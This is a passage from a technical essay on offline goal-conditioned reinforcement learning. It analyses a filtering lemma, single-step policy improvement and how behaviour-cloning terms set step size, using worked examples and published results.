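With γ = 0.99, the allowance 2γε/(1 − γ) equals 198ε. Goal-reaching returns lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 1/198, or about 0.005. For a less successful collector, such as one that reaches its goal after 100 time steps and stays there, for a return of 0.37, ε must be below 0.0019. To limit the loss to 0.1, ε must be at most about 0.0005.

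With such values, the filter keeps few examples. The ratio for a segment is a product over its time steps, so small differences compound. Over 100 time steps, a filter with ε = 0.005 allows an average difference of only about 0.005% per step if all the differences go in the same direction. Nearly all the examples it keeps would be short or come from stretches where the collector acted the same way under both commands.

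Errors in the critic loosen the bound just as much. An error of 0.002 in the score f changes the estimated Q-value by 0.2%. For a Q-value of 0.5, this is an error of 0.001, and if errors of that size can occur everywhere, the bound allows a loss of 0.2. A trained neural network is very unlikely to be this accurate for every state and action. RL Theory shows how to control the largest error for linear models by choosing which state-action pairs to measure, and describes the corresponding questions for neural networks as completely open. An offline learner can't use this method because it can't choose which pairs to measure.

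These figures describe the worst case, in which the actor makes the most harmful mistake the errors permit at every time step. Actual losses may be far smaller, and a method can work well even when the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

### An actor that does worse than the collector

A small example shows what can go wrong without the filter. A delivery robot starts in a lobby, and its commanded goal is room g1 or room g2, equally often. Action J takes it to a junction, where it can turn left to g1 or right to g2. Action K takes it into a lift that goes to g1 with probability 0.6 and to the basement otherwise. Every trip takes two time steps and the robot stays where it arrives, so discounting multiplies every probability below by the same factor, 0.99, which is omitted here.

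The collector takes J on 98% of its trips, whatever the command, and then always turns towards its commanded goal. It takes K on the other 2%. When it pursues g1, it succeeds with probability 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.992.

| Action in the lobby | Chance of g1 when the collector pursues g1 | Chance of g1 in the pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.5 |
| K | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Half of the recorded trips through the junction ended in g2 because the collector had been commanded to go there. As with the two doors to the study, the critic pools the trips made under both commands, so it gives J a value of 0.5 for reaching g1. It gives K a value of 0.6, so the greedy actor takes the lift, and its probability of reaching g1 falls from 0.992 to 0.6.

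The critic is wrong only in the lobby. At the junction, for g1, it correctly assigns a value of 1 to turning left and 0 to turning right, so an actor that took J would reach g1 every time.

For g2, the actor takes J and turns right, which raises its probability of success from 0.98 to 1, but the average over both goals still falls from 0.986 to 0.8. More data would not help, because these are the exact frequencies. Collecting new data with the new actor would not help either, because that actor would use J only for trips to g2, which would make J look useless for reaching g1.

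The new actor improves on the average policy. The average policy takes J 98% of the time and then turns left or right with equal probability, so it reaches g1 with probability 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.502.

### What the filter misses

The filter would not have prevented this failure. Every recorded trip to g1 through the junction had g1 as its commanded goal, so the numerator and denominator of the filter's ratio are the same and the ratio equals one. For the trips by lift, the ratio is one because the collector takes the lift equally often under both commands. Even with ε = 0, the filter keeps every example whose future state is g1 or g2. It might discard examples that end at the junction, in the lift or in the basement, but discarding them could not make J look better than K for reaching g1.

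The example contradicts Lemma 4.2 as stated. With ε = 0, the lemma guarantees that the new actor reaches g1 with probability at least 0.992, but here it does so with probability 0.6. The weak point in the proof is the last inequality in the comparison of Q_g and Q_h, which requires a trip to g1 by way of J to be about as likely under the command g2 as under g1. Under g2 it never happens. The filter does not compare these two likelihoods, because it checks a trajectory only against the goal it reached, and this trajectory reached its commanded goal.

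The rest of the proof is sound, so the bound holds under a stronger condition. After any state and action, the collector must produce nearly the same distribution of trajectories under every command, with a difference of at most ε as measured by the sum in the proof. This is a property of the collector, and a learner cannot create it by discarding examples. The condition also makes the guarantee much less interesting. When ε is below 0.005, the command for the remaining steps can change the collector's chance of reaching g by at most 0.005 after any given first action, so the guarantee applies only to collectors that barely respond to commands.

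To use the filter, the learner must also know the commanded goal of every trajectory and the collector's action probabilities under two different commands. An agent that gathers its own data can record both, but an offline dataset often contains neither.

In experiments, the filter has brought no clear benefit. Eysenbach and colleagues tested contrastive reinforcement learning with several values of ε and report that filtering can hurt performance, though in the caption to their results they claim only that good performance is possible without it. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues tested filtered imitation on a task in which a point moves between rooms, once with initially random data and once with a skewed set of goals. They expected a small ε to hurt performance by shrinking the dataset, but it did not. They suggest that removing harmful examples may have made up for the lost data.

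Both teams left the filter out of their main experiments. This amounts to setting ε to infinity, so the bound places no limit on the loss. Lemma 4.2 therefore does not explain the published success rates, though they may be good evidence that contrastive reinforcement learning works.

### Which policy the actor improves on

The guarantee against the average policy β is the policy-improvement theorem, which needs neither a filter nor an ε. The theorem requires the critic's values to be those of β, which is true in the lift example but not in the one with the whistling visitors.

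The average policy can be easy to beat. If a hundred equally common goals lie at the ends of a hundred corridors and the collector always reaches its goal, the average policy β picks a corridor at random and reaches any given goal about 1% of the time. An actor that succeeds 10% of the time is ten times better than β but still far worse than the collector.

The actor has no such general guarantee against β_g, the collector pursuing the same goal. The bound with 2γε/(1 − γ) applies if commands hardly affect the collector's behaviour, but then β_g and β are nearly the same policy anyway. In the lift example they are very different, and the actor's 0.6 falls between 0.502 for β and 0.992 for β_g.

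Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues proved the two corresponding results for imitation. Imitating relabelled data gives a policy at least as good as the average policy, but it can be worse than the collector's policy for a particular goal. In their example, which has one state, one decision and two equally common tasks, imitation lowers the reward by about 13%.

A greedy actor with an exact critic would not fail on that problem. It ignores how often the collector took each action, whereas imitation starts from the collector's average action frequencies and only shifts them towards better actions, so frequent bad actions keep some of their probability. The problem also has only one decision, so there are no later choices by the collector to distort an action's value. Mixed commands mislead the greedy actor only when an action's value depends on later choices, as the value of J depends on the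 turn at the junction.

How often this matters in practice depends on the data. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues argue that averaging over commands is harmless when different tasks visit different states, and can even help when tasks call for similar actions, because it reduces noise. It does harm when tasks share states but need different actions there. They tested a correction that removes the averaged action frequencies from imitation. The median improvement was a negligible 3% on an existing set of goal-reaching benchmarks, but rose to about 62% after they skewed the distribution of goals. This is only indirect evidence about contrastive reinforcement learning, because the correction addresses action frequencies and not the pooled Q-values. But it suggests that the problem can go unnoticed on benchmarks with evenly spread goals.

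Pooling also has an advantage. *A Connection between One-Step Regularization and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a policy tied to the average behaviour, unlike one tied to β_g, may use any action that the collector took in pursuit of some other goal. For example, if the collector took a quick path through the garden only when heading for the shed, an actor that draws on the pooled data can use the same path to reach the gate.

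Later papers vary in how carefully they state which policy's values the critic learns. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) says the critic learns the Q-function of the goal-conditioned policy, which would justify a comparison with β_g. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) specifies that when the data contain several commanded goals, the relevant distribution is averaged over those goals.

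For many offline tasks, the average policy is the only baseline, because Lemma 4.2 covers only goals that the collector might have been given. For example, the script that collected OGBench's block-handling data was never given the goal of building a stack, so the only baseline for an actor that has to build one is how often the script's random moves would have produced it.

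## How far one exact step can get beyond the demonstrator

A real critic makes errors, and pooling data from several commands can distort even a well-trained critic's estimates. To find the limit of a single improvement step, suppose instead that one policy β produced all the data, the critic gives the exact Q-values of β for every state and action, and the actor always takes the action with the highest value. Any remaining gap between the new policy and the best possible one must then come from taking only one step.

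### The performance-difference lemma

The policy-improvement theorem guarantees that the new policy is no worse than β, but not how much better it is. The performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, gives the exact difference. It uses the advantage of an action,

A^β(s, a) = Q^β(s, a) − V^β(s)

which is the gain from taking action a once and then following β, compared with following β from the start. An action has a positive advantage if it is better than what the demonstrator does on average in that state.

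Brandfonbrener and colleagues state the lemma for any new policy π. Written as a sum along a trajectory, it is

J(π) − J(β) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t A^β(s_t, a_t) ]

where J is a policy's expected return from the starting state.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the proof in a few lines. On average, the advantage at time t equals r_t + γV^β(s_{t+1}) − V^β(s_t). When we multiply this by γ^t and sum over all time steps, each V^β(s_{t+1}) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so every value cancels except V^β(s₀). The sum is therefore the return of π minus the return of β.

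The new policy's total gain over the demonstrator is the sum of the demonstrator's advantages along the new policy's path. A greedy policy takes the action with the largest advantage in each state. That advantage is never negative, so the total gain cannot be negative either.

But choosing the action with the largest advantage in each state does not always give the largest possible sum of advantages. Some paths begin with a negative-advantage action and then reach a state where a very large advantage is available, and a greedy policy never takes such a path.

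### A random walker, where one step is enough

Suppose five places lie on a line, numbered 0 to 4, with the goal at 4. The demonstrator moves left or right with equal probability, except at 0, where it can only move right. This random walk takes an average of 16 − i² moves to reach the goal from place i, or 16 from place 0.

The table compares the average number of moves to the goal when the walker makes one chosen move and then goes back to walking at random. The averages include the chosen move.

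| Place | Random walk | Right first | Left first | Moves saved by going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | not possible | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 17 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 6 |

Going right is better everywhere, so the greedy policy always goes right and reaches the goal in 4 moves. The advantages in the last column, measured in moves, add up to 12, the difference between 16 and 4. The discounted goal-reaching objective ranks the actions the same way. With γ = 0.99, the value of place 0 rises from 0.866 to 0.970.

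*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) proves that one step gives an optimal policy on a similar chain of any length, in which the walker can also stay put at either end. The improvement grows with the length of the line. If the goal is n places away, the random walk above takes n² moves on average and the greedy policy takes n. At a distance of 100, the random walk averages 10,000 moves and the greedy policy takes 100.

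The demonstrator is about as unskilled as possible, but one step of policy improvement only needs its values to rank the places correctly. They do, because even someone who wanders at random benefits from starting closer to the goal.

### Two rooms, where one step stops short

In the next example, the demonstrator's mistakes change the ranking of actions. From the start s0, the demonstrator goes left or right with equal probability. Left leads to room A, where every action reaches the goal with probability 0.5. Right leads to room B, where action x always reaches the goal and action y always fails. The demonstrator chooses x only 20% of the time.

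The demonstrator therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. Every successful trip takes two moves, so discounting scales all the values equally and can be left out.

At s0, going left has a Q-value of 0.5 and going right has 0.2, so the greedy policy goes left and succeeds half the time. In room B, x has a value of 1 and y has a value of 0, so the policy would choose x, but it never reaches room B.

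| Policy | At s0 | In room B | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | left or right, equally often | x 20% of the time | 0.35 |
| After one greedy step | left | x | 0.5 |
| After two greedy steps | right | x | 1.0 |

As with the shortcut through the door, the first step computes B's value from the demonstrator's behavior there, including mistakes that the new policy would not repeat. The second step uses B's value under the new policy, which is 1, so the agent goes right.

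The performance-difference lemma gives the same result. At s0, going left has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15, and room A adds nothing to it. Going right has an advantage of −0.15, but choosing x in room B then adds 0.8, for a total of 0.65. The greedy policy still goes left because the advantage of going right is negative at s0.

If the demonstrator chose x more than half the time, one step would be enough. But one step can miss a good route even when the demonstrator is fairly competent, if the route is long. Suppose that room B required several correct actions in a row, with any mistake ending the trip, and that the demonstrator got each one right 80% of the time. With three such actions, B would be worth 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 and the greedy policy would go right, but with four, B would be worth 0.41 and the policy would go left. One step therefore tends to undervalue long routes that need precision,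 even when the new policy could follow them perfectly.

Training the actor further against the same critic does not help, because the critic's value for B stays at 0.2. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) uses "step" for a move of the actor and studies chains of such moves against a fixed critic. These moves do not evaluate the new policy, which TD learning can do.

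Two steps of policy improvement are not always enough either. Suppose that before s0 the agent must choose between continuing to s0 and entering a room C, from which it reaches the goal with probability 0.6 whatever it does. The demonstrator again chooses each option equally often.

| | Demonstrator | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success from s0 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
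| Success from the new start | 0.475 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The second step makes s0 worth 1, but it chooses actions using the values of the first step's policy, under which s0 was worth only 0.5. The agent therefore still enters room C, and success from the new start stays at 0.6 until the third step raises it to 1. Someone who tested the policy only from the new start would see no gain from the second step and might wrongly conclude that further steps were pointless. Each step can extend the effect of an improvement at a distant state back by as little as one decision.

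### When one step is optimal

Gulcehre and colleagues give a set of conditions under which one step on exact values always produces an optimal policy:

- Each action has only one possible outcome in each state.
- Every trajectory ends after finitely many time steps.
- There is no discount.
- The only reward comes at the end and has one of two values, for success or failure.
- From every state where success is possible at all, the demonstrator has some chance of succeeding.

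The proof is by induction along the new policy's trajectory. In a state where the demonstrator might succeed, at least one action has a value above that of certain failure, so the greedy policy takes such an action. Because the action's outcome is certain, success must still be possible in the next state. The same reasoning applies in every later state. The trajectory has to end, and it cannot end in failure, so it ends in success.

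Gulcehre and colleagues point out that the demonstrator's average performance does not matter. One success in a million attempts would be enough, provided the critic's values are exact. They suggest that many tasks meet the conditions, such as reaching a goal within a time limit or driving for a fixed period without crashing.

The two-room example breaks the condition that outcomes be certain, because chance decides what happens in room A. If the 0.5 had come from the demonstrator's good and bad choices in A, the new policy would have gone left, chosen well and succeeded every time.

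One step of improvement values each action by assuming that the demonstrator makes every later decision. It can therefore find any improvement that comes from changing a single decision, but it can miss one that needs two changes together. Suppose that opening a safe takes two unusual actions in a row, and the demonstrator never takes either. The first action then has a value of zero, because the demonstrator would not follow it with the second.

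*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a special case for language models that solve mathematical problems. Each action adds a piece of text, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In this setting, it is optimal to always choose the action with the highest value under a uniformly random policy. A random policy almost never solves a problem, so nobody could measure those values directly. The paper's practical method bases its estimates on a pretrained language model and samples among good continuations instead of always taking the best, so its good results do not directly test the theorem.

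Contrastive reinforcement learning does use a discount, so the conditions of Gulcehre and colleagues do not cover it. But part of the conclusion survives if every action has a certain outcome and the number of states is finite. Let M(s) be the highest Q-value in state s for a given goal. If the greedy action leads to a state s′ that is not the goal, there is no reward yet, so

M(s) = γ V^β(s′) ≤ γ M(s′)

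M therefore grows by a factor of at least 1/γ with every move until the agent reaches the goal. The agent cannot return to an earlier state, because M would have to fall back to its earlier value, so it must reach the goal from any state where M is above zero. Because M never exceeds one, the number of moves is also limited. With γ = 0.99 and a starting M of 0.5, the agent arrives within 69 moves.

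This guarantees that the agent arrives, but not that it takes the fastest route. Suppose the demonstrator always completes a 50-move route, but completes a 5-move route only 20% of the time and otherwise gives up. The long route has a value of 0.99⁴⁹ = 0.61 and the short one 0.2 × 0.99⁴ = 0.19. After one step of policy improvement, the agent always takes the long route, even though it could follow the short one without a mistake.

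### The worst case for policy iteration

Without such conditions, the guarantee for one step is weak. Scherrer (2013), in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, measures progress by the largest gap in any state between the current policy's value and the optimal value. Each exact step multiplies this gap by at most γ.

An agent that takes one optimal action and then follows β falls short of the optimum only from the next state onwards, and the discount multiplies that shortfall by γ. The new policy is at least as good as this agent, because greedy improvement does at least as well as any single change of action.

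With γ = 0.99, one step is thus guaranteed to close only 1% of the largest gap. In goal-reaching, where values lie between 0 and 1, it takes 230 steps to guarantee a gap below 0.1. A single step can do much better, as in the walker and two-room examples, but the general theory does not guarantee this.

Scherrer also bounds the number of steps until policy iteration stops at an exactly optimal policy. With n states and m state-action pairs, the bound is

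(m − n) ⌈ (1/(1 − γ)) log(1/(1 − γ)) ⌉

For a grid of 225 cells with four actions each and γ = 0.99, this comes to 311,175 steps, which is large but far smaller than the number of possible policies, 4²²⁵ or about 10¹³⁵.

The bound becomes useless as γ approaches one. *Improved bound on the worst case complexity of Policy Iteration* (Hollanders, Gerencsér and colleagues, 2014) gives a bound that does not depend on γ, but it is roughly kⁿ/n steps for n states with k actions each, not far below the total number of policies.

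Some problems need exponentially many steps of policy iteration. Earlier examples relied on actions with random outcomes, but Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this can also happen when every outcome is deterministic, even with at most two actions per state. In their construction, the policy's choices represent a binary number, and policy iteration counts up through all of its values. A version with 30 binary digits has 3,549 states and needs more than a billion steps.

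This is a warning about policy iteration in general, but it has little bearing on contrastive reinforcement learning. The 30-digit version uses carefully chosen rewards throughout and needs a discount within 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of one. Scherrer's bound rules out exponential growth at γ = 0.99.

Goal-reaching is easier still if each action in a given state has only one possible outcome and the agent stays at the goal once it arrives. After one exact improvement step, the policy acts optimally in every state one move from the goal. The values of those states are then correct, so a second step makes the policy optimal in states two moves away, and so on. The number of steps needed is therefore at most the number of moves in the shortest route from the farthest state to the goal.

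Upper bounds are also of little help in judging whether one step is enough, because they only limit how long policy iteration can take. In *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023) conclude from a bound like Scherrer's that one step fails to find the optimal policy on most tasks, but this does not follow. They add that policy iteration often converges much sooner in practice. Scherrer likewise reports that it converges in very few steps, and that on randomly generated problems the number of steps often grows more slowly than the number of states.

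Gulcehre and colleagues built a grid world where one exact step of policy improvement does not quite reach the optimum. A uniformly random policy has a value of −9.518 in the starting cell. One exact step raises this to 42.160, and the optimum is 42.359, so the step achieves 99.6% of the possible gain.

### How often one step is enough in games

A hand-built grid cannot show how common this is. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) examines 155 existing deterministic environments. They comprise 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the procedurally generated Procgen games, and 33 small grid worlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 time steps. A program listed every state, tens of millions in some cases, so that Q-values could be calculated exactly.

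"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" tested whether acting greedily on the Q-values of a policy that chooses every action with equal probability is optimal. It was in 104 of the 155 environments (67%). The paper also reports results for PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves its policy many times while collecting new data, trained for up to five million time steps in each environment.

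| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy step was optimal | 80 | 24 |
| One greedy step was not optimal | 15 | 36 |

One exact step from random behaviour was enough in 84% of the 95 environments that PPO solved, and in 40% of the others. This suggests that many popular benchmarks are easy in the same way as the random walk, because states that are good for a random policy are also good for an expert.

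Environments that one step could not solve usually needed only a little more planning. Laidlaw and colleagues call an environment k-QVI-solvable if an agent can act optimally by planning its best next k actions and assuming random behaviour after that. One greedy step is k = 1. The two-room problem needs k = 2, since the agent has to consider going right and then choosing x. The version with room C needs k = 3. Nearly all of the 155 environments were solvable with a very small k.

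In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with a 25% chance at each time step that the environment would repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They counted an environment as solved if the agent achieved at least 95% of the optimal return, measured from the lowest possible return. One greedy step was enough in more than half of the environments, and many others needed a k between 2 and 5.

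Both studies started from uniformly random behaviour, whereas a real demonstrator has habits. A skilled demonstrator's values may be closer to the optimal ones, but a habit such as choosing x only 20% of the time can make a good room look worse than it would under random behaviour. The 67% is therefore not an estimate for recorded human data. The environments also had ordinary game rewards, while an offline goal-reaching agent must handle many different goals.

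Even where one exact step is optimal, finding the exact values may be impossible. Suppose a game lasts 50 moves with three actions each, and only one of the 3⁵⁰ possible sequences wins. At each move along that sequence, the correct action has a small positive value under random play and the other two have a value of zero, so a greedy step on exact values wins every time. But a random player would win about once in 7 × 10²³ games, and the values estimated from its games would all be zero until it won.

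The effective horizon takes this difficulty into account. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan define it through a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, plays m random games to the end after each one, and commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average. It then repeats this for the next action. With A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is the smallest possible value of

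k + log_A m

where m is the number of random games that the algorithm needs, for a given k, to find an optimal policy at least half the time. For episodes of T time steps, the algorithm uses T²A^H time steps of experience, where H is the effective horizon.

In the game with one winning sequence, H is about 50, the full number of moves. In the first 50 moves of the Atari game Freeway, which also has three actions, H is at most 10.2. One exact step is optimal in both games, but a learner could realistically estimate the values that step requires only in Freeway.

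## How the behaviour-cloning term sets the size of the step

A critic can only extrapolate its scores for unrecorded actions, so offline contrastive reinforcement learning adds a behaviour-cloning term that rewards the actor for giving recorded actions a high probability. The weight of this term determines how far the new policy moves from the demonstrator.

### Why a greedy actor fails on fixed data

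With enough unfamiliar actions to choose from, the highest score is usually a mistake. In the earlier hall example, turning left scored 1.10 for reaching the study and turning right scored −0.69. Suppose there are also a hundred actions that nobody in the recordings took there, each with a true score of −2, and that the critic's errors on them are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5. The largest of a hundred such errors is typically 2.5 standard deviations, or about 3.8. The highest-scoring of these actions therefore scores about 1.8, and the actor selects it over turning left.

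Choi and colleagues explain that when a method bootstraps from the actor's own choices, an overrated action enters the targets for earlier states and the error propagates through training. The contrastive critic never trains on the actor's actions, so an overrated action can make the actor worse without adding error to the critic.

### The offline objective

Eysenbach and colleagues train the offline actor to maximise

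E[ (1 − λ) f(s, a, g) + λ log π(a_rec | s, g) ]

Here a is an action sampled from the actor, a_rec is the action recorded in state s, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 this is the greedy objective, and with λ = 1 it is goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC).

The goal g is a state that the same trajectory reached later. If g were a random state, the recorded action would be unrelated to it, and the cloning term would train the actor to copy β(a | s) regardless of the goal.

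They also train two or five critics and use the lowest score. An unfamiliar action then scores highly only if every critic overrates it. If five critics made independent errors, the highest score among the hundred actions in the hall would be about −1.5, safely below the scores of both recorded turns. Real networks trained on the same data probably share many errors, so the protection is weaker. Five critics did better than two on four of six maze tasks, which Eysenbach and colleagues interpret as evidence that larger capacity helps. Lower scores for unfamiliar actions could also explain the improvement.

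### A penalty with an exact solution

A closely related objective has a simple solution that shows what "the size of the step" means. It replaces the cloning term with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from β,

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ_a π(a) log [ π(a) / β(a) ]

which is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if π takes an action that β never takes. For one state and one goal, the actor maximises

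Σ_a π(a) log Q(a) − κ KL(π ‖ β)

where κ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The −log p(g) in the critic's score again makes no difference.

To solve this, define the policy

π_κ(a) = β(a) Q(a)^(1/κ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Since log Q is κ times log Q^(1/κ), the objective equals

κ log Z − κ KL(π ‖ π_κ)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π_κ ∝ β·Q^(1/κ).

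A large κ leaves the policy close to β. As κ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the action with the highest Q-value among those that β sometimes takes.

With exact Q-values, each of these policies is at least as good as β. Weighting actions by an increasing function of Q never lowers the average Q-value in any state, which is the condition for the policy-improvement theorem. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park et al., 2025) proves the result for any non-negative weight that increases with the action's advantage.

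### Imitation is already a step

With enough data, GCBC learns the probability of each action given that g followed. Bayes' rule gives

P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)

Since p(g | s, a) is the Q-value, this policy is proportional to β·Q, which is the KL-penalised solution with κ = 1. Unlike plain cloning, which ignores the goal, goal-relabelled imitation therefore includes a step of policy improvement, even though it never computes a value.

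Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues derive the same identity and prove the improvement directly. Under the new policy, the average Q-value in a state is

E_β[Q²] / E_β[Q] = V^β + Var_β(Q) / V^β

The gain from imitation is the variance of the Q-values over the demonstrator's actions, divided by the state's value. It is therefore zero in a state where the demonstrator always took the same action, or where every action worked equally well.

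GCBC also gains little where the demonstrator rarely takes good actions. In the hall, turning left is six times as likely to lead to the study as turning right. If the demonstrator turned each way equally often, GCBC turns left 86% of the time when its goal is the study. If the demonstrator turned left on only one visit in a thousand, GCBC turns left on about six in a thousand. An actor would need a κ of about 0.26 to turn left half the time with this demonstrator.

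### When a larger step is worse

In the two-room example, the demonstrator goes either left, to a room where success has probability 0.5, or right, to a room where a good action always succeeds but the demonstrator usually picks the bad one. The table shows the KL-penalised solution computed with the demonstrator's exact Q-values. The third column averages those Q-values over the policy's initial choice between left and right.

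| κ | Probability of going left | Average Q-value at the start | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step (demonstrator) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.613 | 0.384 | 0.694 |
| 1 (GCBC) | 0.714 | 0.414 | 0.643 |
| 0.5 | 0.862 | 0.459 | 0.569 |
| Greedy limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As the step grows, the average Q-value rises but actual success falls. Even a small step corrects the behaviour in the right-hand room, because the bad action there has a value of zero and so loses all its probability. Larger steps then steer the agent away from that room, because the critic's values are accurate for the demonstrator and so still reflect the demonstrator's mistakes there. Every policy in the table still beats the demonstrator, as the theorem guarantees, but the theorem does not guarantee that larger steps give larger gains.

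The random walker on a line of five places shows the opposite problem. With γ = 0.99, a few wasted moves hardly change the Q-value. When the walker is one place from the goal, moving towards it has a Q-value only 12% higher than moving away, so GCBC moves towards it 53% of the time. GCBC takes an average of 14.6 moves to cross the whole line, compared with 16 for the random walk and 4 for the greedy policy. With κ = 0.1, the average is 8.0.

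The best κ therefore depends on the task, and finding it normally means training several actors. Frans and colleagues avoid this with a policy that turns random noise into an action through a series of small movements. One network learns these movements both with the goal as an input and without it. At test time, they combine its two outputs as

(1 − w) × output without the goal + w × output with the goal

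Setting w = 1 gives GCBC, and a larger w amplifies the goal's effect on the policy. In the ideal case, the resulting policy is proportional to β·Q^w, so w corresponds to 1/κ and the user can change it without retraining. This method beat ordinary GCBC across tasks with state inputs and camera images, sometimes doubling the success rate.

In the experiments with a separately trained value function, performance rose with w up to a point and then collapsed. Those experiments used a simpler label, which records only whether an action is better than average and gives it a weight of 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to the power w changes nothing, so the exponent formula cannot explain why w affected performance.

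### When imitation fails, and how normalisation repairs it

Imitation improves on the average policy β, but it can do worse than the collector did for a particular goal. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues explain this by splitting imitation into two operations, averaging the collector's policies over its goals and reweighting that average by Q. Reweighting always helps, but averaging can do more harm than reweighting makes up for.

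Suppose a machine has two buttons. Button 1 produces a blue or an orange ball with equal probability, and button 2 produces an orange ball with probability 0.9. The collector's goal is blue in 90% of trials, and in those it presses button 1. In the other 10% its goal is orange, and it presses button 2. For orange, GCBC gives button 1 a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and button 2 a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It therefore presses button 1, the wrong button, 83% of the time and gets an orange ball with probability 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the average policy and 0.9 for the collector when its goal is orange.

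The proposed repair, normalisation, starts from the collector's behaviour for the goal in question instead of the average:

π(a | s, g) ∝ β_g(a | s) × π_GCBC(a | s, g) / β(a | s)

The ratio on the right is proportional to Q, so this reweights β_g. In practice, the learner trains one policy by GCBC and another by plain cloning, samples several actions from β_g, and picks among them with probabilities proportional to the ratio. For orange balls, the collector only presses button 2, so the normalised policy does too.

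Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a blue goal and an orange goal, where the collector pursued blue nine times as often. Ordinary imitation learned a nearly optimal route to blue only, while the normalised version learned routes to both. They also built offline datasets in which the collector took its best action only 5% of the time, and normalisation improved the median result on these by about 149%. Normalisation requires β_g, however, which a learner cannot estimate if the dataset does not include the commanded goals. It also keeps the pooled Q-values, so it corrects the action frequencies but not any distortion in the critic's values.

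A strong cloning term can protect against mixed commands as well as against errors on unfamiliar actions. In the delivery-robot example, pooled data misled the greedy actor into taking the lift, and it reached room g1 with probability 0.6, against the collector's 0.992. GCBC multiplies the same misleading values by the average frequency β, which is 0.98 for the junction, so it still goes there 97.6% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.990.

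### What the practical cloning term does differently

The objective that Eysenbach and colleagues use offline does not have π ∝ β·Q^(1/κ) as its exact solution. For one state and goal, let b(a) be the probability that GCBC gives to action a. The objective is then

(1 − λ) Σ_a π(a) f(a) + λ Σ_a b(a) log π(a)

Apart from a constant, the second sum is −KL(b ‖ π). This is called the forward KL divergence, while the earlier penalty, KL(π ‖ β), is the reverse. For recorded actions, the solution is

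π(a) = λ b(a) / ( μ − (1 − λ) f(a) )

where μ is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to one.

Because b is already proportional to β·Q, the strongest cloning term gives κ = 1, not a copy of β. When λ is close to 1, the solution is approximately b·Q^((1−λ)/λ), which is proportional to β·Q^(1/λ), so λ acts as κ. The match is fairly good even at λ = 0.5, where the exact formula gives a success rate of 0.581 in the two-room example, against 0.569 for κ = 0.5.

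The two objectives differ most on unrecorded actions. The reverse penalty rules them out. The forward term only requires the actor to keep some probability on each recorded action, and the rest can go to any action. Suppose the demonstrator in the hall turned each way equally often and λ = 0.5. An unrecorded action with a mistaken score of 1.8 gets no probability, but one with a mistaken score of 3 gets 51%. Taking the minimum over several critics is therefore a useful second defence against mistaken high scores.

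Neural actors for continuous actions often output a single action or a bell-shaped distribution around one. Choi and colleagues prove that a cloning term based on squared distance pulls a deterministic actor towards the average recorded action. If half the people in the recordings pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the average action leads into the pillar, and the critic's term has to push the actor to one side.

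The practical objective nevertheless works well. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of turning a critic into a policy. Weighted cloning imitates recorded actions and gives better ones larger weights, as in the KL-penalised solution. Sampling draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest value. The gradient method follows the critic's gradient with a cloning term, as offline contrastive reinforcement learning does. The gradient method matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. With a contrastive critic in a large maze, the average scores were 37 for weighted cloning, 51 for sampling and 58 for the gradient method. Leaving the recorded actions is risky when the critic is wrong, but it may also let the actor find slightly better actions between them.

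### A critic penalty that gives the same policy

Some offline methods penalise the critic instead of the actor. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of the current actor's actions and raises those of recorded actions. It also re-estimates the current actor's Q-values as the actor changes, so it takes many improvement steps. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues prove that a method of this kind, with a penalty coefficient of exactly 1, gives the same policy as a one-step method with a KL penalty.

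In their version, each critic update sets

Q(s, a) ← [ r(s, a) + γ E_π Q(s′, a′) ] × β(a | s) / π(a | s)

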